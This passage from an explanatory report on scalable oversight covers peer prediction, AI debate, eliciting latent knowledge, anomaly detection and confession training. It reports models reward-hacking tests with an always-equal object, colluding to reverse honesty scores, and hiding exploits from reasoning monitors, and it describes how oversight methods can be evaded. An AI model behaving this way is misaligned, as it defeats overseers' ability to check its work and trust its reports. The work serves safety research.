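The formula works because specialists never reject a right answer and have a 1 in *K* − 1 chance of rejecting any given wrong one. With four options, they therefore catch a third of the AI's errors on average. If they reject its answer in 20 of 300 cases, it probably made about 60 errors, which gives an accuracy of 80%.

These judgments carry less information than right answers. The estimate needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* rejections to be as precise as it would be with one right answer, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. That is 3.5 rejections with four options and 80% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem on Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the estimate's standard deviation was 16 percentage points. The estimates were much better on medical exam questions. With 300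 rejections per run, those for GPT-5-nano averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as its score on the full answer key.

Yin and colleagues used no specialists in these experiments. They generated the rejections from known answers, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists might reject a right answer because it looks strange, which is the main danger with alien solutions. If there are four options and the specialist responsible for the right one fails to recognise it 30% of the time, a perfect AI system would appear to be only about 73% accurate. The method also needs a fixed list of options, and an alien solution may not be on it.

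### Peer prediction

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores AI systems by how much their answers help predict other systems' answers. The method, *peer prediction*, comes from economics, where researchers designed it to reward honest reports that nobody can verify.

Qiu and colleagues explain the idea in a set of slides with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds one turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that many people will say 3, but someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. A person who can't solve the puzzle can therefore learn who understands it best from how well people predict one another's answers.

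In the version for AI systems, a separate model called the expert estimates how likely system *t* is to give the answer *Aₜ*, before and after reading system *s*'s answer *Aₛ*. System *s* then scores

log P(*Aₜ* | *Aₛ*) − log P(*Aₜ*),

added up over all the other systems and experts. If reading *Aₛ* raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, system *s* gains log 3, or about 1.10. If the estimate falls to 0.1, it loses about 0.69. The expert only has to predict answers, so it can be much weaker than the systems it helps to score.

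If all the systems and experts start with the same beliefs about which answers tend to occur together, no system can expect to gain by lying when everyone else is honest, and no other stable set of strategies gives a higher average reward. Shared beliefs are a strong condition, but Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately the best strategy when beliefs differ, provided that the pool is large and its members' beliefs are drawn from the same population. For example, with four possible answers and moderate values for the other quantities in their formula, the guarantee requires about 1,500 systems and as many experts.

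Their experiments used far fewer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge worked less well.

The scores predict correctness less reliably. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had 500 million parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Across topics within a field, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, but an overseer may not have such questions for the hardest problems.

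Collusion can reverse the scores, and the proofs cover only a system that lies alone. In one experiment with four systems, the scores favoured honesty when one system was deceptive, but favoured deception when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, the scores still favoured honesty when two were deceptive, and were mixed when three were.

Systems can make the same error without colluding. Under the theorem, they gain by reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true. If every system believes that the circle turns three times, each can honestly say so, and none will gain by giving the correct answer, four. The overlap that Zhang and colleagues found between two companies' models suggests that this could happen often.

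A system that is the only one to have made a discovery has the opposite problem. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that if the discovery has no connection with anyone else's answer, reporting it earns nothing because it doesn't help predict those answers. They suggest making the group so large and varied that no system can be sure it is the only one that knows, but they don't consider this a robust solution.

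## Debate and judging with AI assistance

Unlike peer prediction, debate lets a system that has made a discovery argue for it, and it rewards a second system for attacking the argument. This relies on the fact that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to see once someone points it out. The judges in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues missed most of the slips in strong models' solutions, but checking one suspicious step is much easier than finding it in a long solution.

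Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which won. Training then makes the winner's behaviour more common.

### A debate about code that nobody has read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that writes a change to a program, too large and complex for a person to review in full. The debate might go like this:

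1. The critic says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author works through the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The critic picks out one step, which calls a function from an outside library, and says that this function doesn't do what the author thinks.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one the company runs.

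The judge only has to look up the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code. If each exchange halves the part of the solution still in dispute, narrowing a million steps to one takes only 20 exchanges.

Honesty is the better strategy in this game only under certain conditions. If the solution has a flaw, the critic must be able to find it, and the two sides must be able to narrow their dispute to a question the judge can answer. The author must be able to refute false accusations, or critics will learn to invent flaws. The judge can make some mistakes, because honesty still gets more reward on average if the honest side wins 60% of the time. But if one kind of lie usually fools the judge, the systems will learn to tell it in training.

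Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that in an idealised debate, a judge with limited computing power can settle problems far too hard to solve alone. Their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest critic can always find the flaw in a false argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real systems by splitting a false claim into parts so that one part must be wrong but nobody can work out which. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

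Suppose an AI system claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Any such product has a factor no larger than its square root. The system divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Only one of these claims is false. The critic picks an interval to challenge, the system divides it into ten smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a single number that the judge can test by division. To win, the critic has to pick the right interval about 300 times in a row. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on its difficulty.

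The critic can still determine that the claim is false, because a fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But this doesn't help it win, because a system defending an actual prime could divide up the range in the same way, and the critic would fail to find a factor then too. The judge could run the fast test here, but such a test seldom exists for an alien solution.

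Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation also arose without prompting in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. An earlier proposal by three of them avoids obfuscation by making the author write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the code change, the author would have to write documentation that explains every part and answers every plausible criticism in advance, so the debate would no longer save much work.

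### Prover-estimator debate

The newer proposal replaces the critic, which had to find the flaw, with an *estimator*, which only has to assign each claim a probability of being true. The *prover*, the system that defends the answer, has to show where those estimates are wrong.

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
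3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains when the change is in the direction it predicted and loses when it is in the other direction. The estimator's gain or loss is the reverse.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the two systems gain or lose according to how far off the estimate was.

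For example, suppose the estimator gives a claim a 30% chance and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%, the prover gains 0.5 on average. If they imply 20%, it loses 0.1. The protocol multiplies these amounts by a factor that grows each round, so an honest prover who catches the estimator late in the debate can recover its earlier losses.

The prime-number trick no longer works. The estimator runs the fast test and gives the claim a probability near zero. If neither system can locate the factor, the estimator gives each interval a 90% chance of containing none. The prover then has to find an interval where it can predict whether 90% is too high or too low. If it picks an interval at random and marks 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero.

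The guarantee depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Suppose each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion then has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. A claim that needs all five of its subclaims has ρ = 5, because five 1% risks can add up to 5%. If all five subclaims are true and any three would be enough, ρ is only 5/3, because at least three have to be wrong before the conclusion fails.

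Let *d* be the depth of the argument, meaning the number of times that the prover can split a claim. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least

1/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹

on average, whatever the estimator does. Against a suitable estimator, a prover whose answers are right a share *c* of the time earns at most

*c*/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power. With ρ = 5/3 and *d* = 6, an honest prover earns at least 0.028, while one that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.022 + η. If η is small enough, honesty pays better.

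The numbers are much worse for a fragile argument. With ρ = 5, the gap between the two provers shrinks by a factor of 2,187. The estimator's computing bound grows with 1/η², so keeping η below the gap multiplies the bound by about 4.8 million. Each extra subclaim per round further multiplies the bound by about eight. Debate is therefore a poor fit for long mathematical proofs, in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for subclaims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

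If the prover has no stable argument made up of subclaims that it can answer, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. This protects the overseer against exploits, but it can also reject alien solutions that work, because a system that found a good design by trial and error may have no argument for it.

The theorem has had one serious correction, because the original version defined stability incorrectly. Three computer scientists, since added as authors, found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 version. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists by describing how to build one, but nobody can run the procedure because it requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator. The guarantee covers average performance, not each debate, and it assumes that the human verdict in the last round is correct.

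### Judges who trust the AI

Experiments can test whether people's verdicts deserve that trust. The usual design is called *sandwiching* because the AI system's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts judge the system's work, which contains some mistakes, and the experts supply the right answers.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, tested a simple form of assistance in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people working without it, which looked like a good sign for scalable oversight.

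In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and suggested a less encouraging explanation, that many participants had answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On 399 questions from a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none.

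This strategy can score well even if the person never detects a mistake in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and the model gets 70% right regardless of which ones the person knows. The person would score 55% by guessing the rest, but 82% by deferring to the model on them, which is better than either would score alone. If the questions are harder and the person knows only 5% of the answers, the same strategy scores 71.5%, barely better than the model alone, so it adds little where an overseer needs help.

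The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, since hard questions may lead to longer conversations anyway. The pattern also didn't appear in the study's other task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story and so could rarely know the answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments, with two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read a short argument for each answer, in effect a one-turn debate. In the second, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave their initial confidence, read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and then gave a final verdict. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of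 them also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer.

| Experiment | Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| First | People chatting with the model | 69% |
| First | The same, with an argument for each side | 73% |
| Second | GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Second | People who researched the model's answer | 74% |
| Second | The same, with suggestions for checking | 73% |

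People did not beat a policy of accepting every answer in either experiment. In the second, their confidence in the model's answer rose after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant, who could not work out a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research helped somewhat, because people's confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but it rarely changed a verdict for the better.

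The suggestions were part of the problem. Experts who reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Training a critic to win debates would reward it more strongly for finding the decisive fact. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about full debate, and both models are now very old.

They do raise the standard that a debate has to meet. In earlier experiments where debate helped human judges more than a single AI adviser did, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would have scored 50%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with debate or a similar method than with a leading model that simply argued for the answer it thought best.

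A judge may also have a view before the debate starts. Someone deciding whether a powerful system is safe can guess what the system would say, and may already be inclined to believe it. A judge who expects an alien solution to fail may instead take each unanswered question as a sign that it will. Recchia and colleagues tested only misplaced trust, not this opposite bias.

### From known answers to unknown ones

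Sandwiching gives its clearest evidence when a method fails. If people using the method can't catch a model's errors on questions that a surgeon could answer, there is little reason to expect them to do better on questions that nobody can answer.

A success is harder to extend to superhuman systems. Researchers can widen the gap between judge and system in stages, using harder questions or stronger models, and see whether the method's advantage shrinks. A steady advantage would be encouraging, but some expert can answer every question in the test. The experts' answer key includes only flaws that people can recognise, so even a perfect score doesn't show how a judge would cope with flaws that no expert has understood. Judges can also look up established knowledge during the experiment, which they couldn't do for a new discovery.

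### Judging research proposals

Overseers would like AI help with research planning, which has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the other three.

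Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, agreement with researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

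The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs when it could reason at length, but only 48% with little reasoning. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and every other model fell within that range. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

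Low scores on TASTE mean that the models have poor judgment only if the labels are right. Baig and colleagues say that for tasks this hard to verify they have to use human judgment as the ground truth. But the 77% figure measures how often researchers agree with one another, and people with similar training can share a mistake, as two companies' models did on the finance questions. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and traced 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work in practice, some of which an experiment could settle, and 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable, which no experiment can settle.

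The filtering also limits TASTE to the easier cases. A proposal built on an idea that no researcher recognises would probably leave them divided or unsure, so few pairs containing it would pass the filter. For alien solutions, a high score on TASTE would mainly show that a model can predict what experts already think.

Models do much better when they are judged by measured results instead of expert opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them choose the experiments, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts by an estimated margin equivalent to 2.3 times as much computing for experiments (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce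 ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers on standard tests.

These are different skills from choosing between proposals, and a model could be good at running experiments and bad at picking problems. But given the contrast, a low score on TASTE doesn't prove poor research judgment, because when a model and the experts disagree, either could be wrong.

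One way to find out would be to carry out both proposals in a random sample of pairs and compare the results, but this would be slow and expensive. A cheaper substitute is to check which papers other researchers later cited. *TastyBench*, a project by Parv Mahajan and colleagues, tested whether models could predict how quickly papers gather citations and found them quite bad at it. The team suspects that citation speed is a flawed proxy for good research.

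### Flaws that no argument can show

Even an honest and capable critic can influence the judge only through an argument. Suppose that one AI system designs a protein drug and another predicts that it will clump together in the body. The second system learned from millions of proteins, and its prediction combines thousands of weak patterns. It may be right nearly every time, but it can't name a flaw that a chemist would recognise. A judge who rewards only convincing objections will side with the designer.

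Splitting the prediction into smaller claims doesn't help if the judge can't check the smallest ones. One such claim might be that a certain combination of 40 features makes clumping slightly more likely. A person can't tell by looking at this claim whether it's true, and further explanation won't help.

In a prover-estimator debate, the second system could express its doubt as a low probability. If the designer can't show that the estimate is wrong, the protocol rejects the protein. It would also reject a good protein if the designer had reasons for confidence that it couldn't put into words, so the overseer can't tell from a rejection whether the protein is bad. A laboratory could make the protein and see whether it clumps. But for a plan that nobody can safely test, the evidence may exist only inside the two systems, in a form that neither can turn into an argument.

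## Finding out what the system knows about its own solution

A system that can't turn its evidence into an argument may still be able to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a protein will clump. Overseers would like to ask similar questions about exploits, because a system that games a check often has information they lack. Suppose an AI agent writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. The overseer sees only that every test passed, but the agent needed information about the tests to write the program. An overseer who could extract that information from the agent's calculations would have help finding the flaw.

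The overseer can question the system, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or examine its *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. The difficulty with each method is getting it to reveal what the system has worked out rather than what people would expect to hear.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give the best-known statement of the problem. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on methods for keeping powerful AI systems safe. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. It chooses its actions in three steps:

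1. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show.
2. A second model, trained on human judgments, scores how good the predicted video looks.
3. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one with a high score.

One sequence of actions might lock a thief out, while another might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera as the thief takes the real one. Both lead to the same video and score, and people can't follow the actions well enough to see the difference. But the predictor gets the second video right only because its calculations account for the picture. *Latent knowledge* is information like this, which a system uses but does not report.

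Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want safety to depend on them. A system that searches for plans that produce good-looking video may eventually find one that fools every camera, so they would rather ask the predictor what is really happening.

### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

To question the predictor, developers would train a *reporter*, an extra output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would answer perfectly in those cases. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds there. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that conclusion.

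| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is plainly safe | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which the training data can't include, so training gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

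Better labels help up to a point. Someone could plan and carry out a theft, then label the result, which would add examples that fool other people. A human simulator would then have to imitate a person who checks for every trick people can think of. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the simulator could imitate these better-informed people too, and it would still miss any trick they did not understand. Christiano and colleagues think this gap between what the network has learned and what people understand could last, because training a network to predict well may take much less computation than training one that can also teach people what it has learned.

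### Two remedies and their counterexamples

If the training data can't separate the two reporters, developers might penalise some feature of the human simulator, such as its complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so a complexity penalty should favour the translator.

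The counterexample is a predictor with very unfamiliar concepts. Suppose it takes a million numbers to describe how people reason and 100,000 to describe the dictionary for a simple predictor. A more advanced predictor might track atoms and fields instead of objects, so that its dictionary needs ten million numbers to say what counts as a diamond. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty now favours the human simulator. The penalty could therefore fail for the systems whose concepts differ most from ours.

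As another remedy, developers could penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor has to calculate what happens to the diamond before it can calculate what the camera will show. The direct translator therefore needs only the stages up to the point where the diamond's position is settled, while the human simulator needs the finished video.

As a counterexample, Christiano and colleagues imagine a careful thief who hacks the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is hacked, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would read less of the calculation than the direct translator and so receive a smaller penalty, but its answer would be wrong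 if the thief took the diamond.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. A proposal could win by handling every counterexample ARC had already published. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries.

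For instance, one winning proposal considers a thief who raises a fake screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of video. The world has hardly changed since the previous attempt, but the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes". Developers could penalise abrupt changes like this. ARC replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" is a tiny change to a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so a direct translator would change its answers abruptly too.

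ARC's standard was that an idea must be guaranteed to work on every system that might exist, and the contest showed that none of these ideas meets it. It did not show that the problem is unsolvable, or that the ideas would fail on the systems people actually build. Some of the counterexamples also relied on further pessimistic assumptions.

### Checking for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center's next proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, avoids translation by testing only whether the predictor's output arises in the usual way. Developers would start with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and explain how the predictor's calculations produce that appearance. They would then test whether the same explanation holds in a new case. If it didn't, the overseer would learn that something was wrong without having to know what. For example,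 if a thief has swapped the diamond for a copy, the video looks the same, but the explanation that light keeps reflecting from one undisturbed object no longer applies.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* should flag an input when the network handles it in an unusual way, even if the input itself is ordinary. It should not flag a strange input that the network handles normally.

Alien solutions make it hard to decide what counts as the usual reason. Suppose the system protects the diamond with a device nobody has seen before. The camera shows the diamond because light reflects from it, as usual, but the diamond is still there for a new reason. A detector that requires the whole explanation to stay the same would reject this genuine solution along with the exploits, while one that ignores too much of the explanation would accept a fake diamond. Someone has to specify which parts of the explanation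 may change, which is difficult when nobody understands the solution.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not solved this problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, reports that nobody has turned the hope into a precise mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence for it. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies how to estimate a network's behaviour from its internal structure.

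### Experiments with rougher detectors

Other researchers have tried simpler methods that don't need a full explanation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of cases in which several measurements can all look good even though the desired outcome did not occur. One set turns the diamond story into short computer programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and the program measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness among the list's items and checks whether the list's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock, and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements pass.

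The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to make it detect tampering, using trusted cases in which the measurements were right and untrusted cases without labels. The most successful method overall used failed tampering. If the measurements contradict one another, something has interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier of the model's activations, to recognise these cases and hoped it would also detect successful tampering, where the measurements agree.

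| Cases | What the detector has to tell apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | A diamond that is still there from a faked one | Four methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Real profits from a deceived auditor | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Edits made for a given reason from similar edits made for others | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of training on the truth |
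| Computer functions that pass their tests | Correct functions from incorrect ones | No method did much better than the baselines |

Roger and colleagues' discussion and summary table differ on how close the methods came to the best possible performance on the diamond programs. The poor result on computer functions matters more, because that task is the most realistic. Even a model trained on the true answers did badly at it, so the small model may not have known which functions were correct. Roger and colleagues also point out that a model may be able to predict a function's test results without working out whether the function is correct. In that case, no detector could extract the answer.

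Later experiments with somewhat larger models have given stronger but uneven results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors had trusted examples only of correct answers to easy questions and had to flag uses of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

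The usual score for such a detector is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen anomalous case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best average was 0.94 for Mistral 7B but only 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, all the averages were below 0.8 and many were close to 0.5. Both of the best detectors could study the unlabelled test cases in advance, which an overseer who has to catch the first exploit could not do.

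A detector with a score of 0.94 can still miss many anomalous cases. Suppose the suspicion ratings for normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the overseer accepts false alarms on 5% of normal cases. The detector would then catch about 69% of the anomalous cases, and one with a score of 0.79 would catch about 31%.

Detectors can also succeed for the wrong reason. In an earlier version of the experiment, one name always appeared with correct answers and another with the faulty rule. Detection was easier on most tasks, apparently because the name could be detected from the activations. A detector that had learned to spot the name would be useless against an exploit without such a label.

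Monitors can also learn from examples of cheating. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor on the activations of two versions of a model, one trained only on harmless examples and the other only on reward hacks. It then applies the monitor to versions trained on a mixture of the two. This approach depends on hacks that people have already recognised, so there is less reason to expect it to work on hacks unlike any that people have seen.

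### Asking the model whether its solution is right

Recent language models can often say that a solution passes only because of a flaw in the check. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with an incomplete test suite that had three known flaws. One flaw let a program pass without computing the answer by returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything. A complete test suite measured whether solutions were correct but did not affect the reward. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's solutions were hacks.

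Beigi and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and had each one assess the same set of hacks. After 40 training steps, the model's reasoning described 82% of them as correct solutions and identified 11% as wrong. After 200 steps, it described only 14% as correct and identified 74% as wrong. Training on a flawed check had made the model better at both recognising and exploiting the flaws.

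Direct questions also gave an early warning. At about step 103, the model's answers began to show how it could exploit the tests, but it did not hack often until about step 164. Some copies hacked in fewer than 5% of their solutions, but their answers showed that they often recognised the hacks and how they worked. Twenty steps later, such copies hacked in 37% of their solutions.

The model kept this knowledge after it had mostly stopped hacking. When the researchers switched to rewarding the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% of solutions to 3%, but the model recognised hacks about as often as before. An overseer who looked only at its solutions during this period would have thought the problem had gone away. When the flawed tests returned, hacking became frequent again within 22 steps.

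Probes on the model's activations predicted its self-assessments before it wrote them, with a score of 0.86 on the same scale as the anomaly detectors. This is evidence that the assessment exists inside the model before it becomes text. But the researchers trained the probes on the model's answers, so the probes predict the model's answer about a solution and would repeat its mistakes. The experiment also used flaws that people had planted and understood, so it doesn't show that a model would recognise a flaw that nobody has described.

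### Training models to confess

A model that recognises an exploit may have no incentive to mention it, because it could lose the reward by doing so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, it wrote a separate report listing its instructions and whether it had followed each one. A grader scored the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affected the reward for the answer.

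In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without making sure the counts were right, and the first one labelled "(12)" had 11 words. It wrote in its confession that it had failed to meet this requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unreported is higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in half of the cases, it would have left 8.8% of its violations unreported.

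A model trained to confess is a kind of reporter, so it too could become a human simulator. If the grader can recognise only some violations, the model could learn to admit those and leave out the rest. OpenAI tested a version of this by using a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that it is easier to give a true account backed by evidence than to invent a convincing false one.

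That is encouraging, because the human simulator was only a possible outcome, and honesty seems to have been easier to learn in this experiment. But here a stronger evaluator could tell which confessions were true. No evaluator could do that for an alien exploit, and a false account might be as easy to support as a true one. OpenAI describes the work as a limited-scale proof of concept.

After a confession, overseers can discard the solution and repair the check, but if they reduce the reward for the original answer, the system again has an incentive to hide the exploit. They also need to question the system again after a repair, because it may switch to another flaw. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three flaws they studied, the model moved to the remaining one, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks.

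### Reasoning that people reward for looking clean

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so overseers can read it without questioning the model. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025), monitors that read this reasoning caught about 96% to 98% of harmful side tasks when the models were under no pressure to hide them, while monitors that saw only the models' actions caught 8% to 20%. Models can still leave things out of their reasoning. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the model's recognition of how exploits worked appeared only when the researchers asked about it directly.

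If a model is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions an exploit, it can avoid the penalty by giving up the exploit or by no longer mentioning it. It keeps the reward from the check if it only stops mentioning the exploit, but loses that reward if it gives up the exploit and has no other way to pass. Unless the overseer can detect the exploit in some other way, training does not favour giving it up and may favour hiding it.

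Suppose again that 50 solutions pass a weak check and 30 of them are exploits. At first, the model's reasoning mentions the flaw in 27 of the 30. After training against such mentions, the model exploits the check just as often, but its reasoning mentions the flaw in only 3.

| | Solutions with clean reasoning | Exploits among them | Chance that one is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 23 | 3 | 13% |
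| After the penalty | 47 | 27 | 57% |

The share of solutions with clean reasoning rises from 46% to 94%, but clean reasoning is now almost worthless as evidence because the model writes what its overseers like to read, as the human simulator does. A probe or an anomaly detector could lose its value in the same way if developers trained a system to avoid setting it off. These methods work best when developers keep them out of the reward, as they do with held-out tests.

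### Exploits that the system does not recognise

All these ways of questioning a system assume that it has recognised the exploit. Beigi and colleagues found a clear case in which it had not. At step 40, their model was already using the object that equals everything, and in its reasoning it treated this as a proper way to make the output match the target. If asked whether the solution was correct, its honest answer would have been "yes". By step 80 the model was unsure, and by step 140 it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. OpenAI likewise found that when its model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood the instructions or not noticed its mistake.

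A simpler system may never reach the later stages. The robot arm that flipped the Lego brick learned which movements earned a reward, and nothing in its training required it to represent what its designers meant by stacking. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases from their problem, which covers only facts that the system knows and people could understand.

How much an overseer learns from a denial therefore depends on how many exploits the system recognises. Suppose the system honestly reports every exploit it recognises among the same 50 solutions. If it recognises 24 of the 30 exploits, the solutions it vouches for have a 23% chance of being exploits. If it recognises only 6, that chance is 55%, hardly lower than the initial 60%. In both cases, an admission is strong evidence that a solution is an exploit.

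An overseer could estimate the recognition rate by planting flaws and counting how many the system reports. But people understand the flaws they plant, and the rate may be much lower for flaws they have never thought of.

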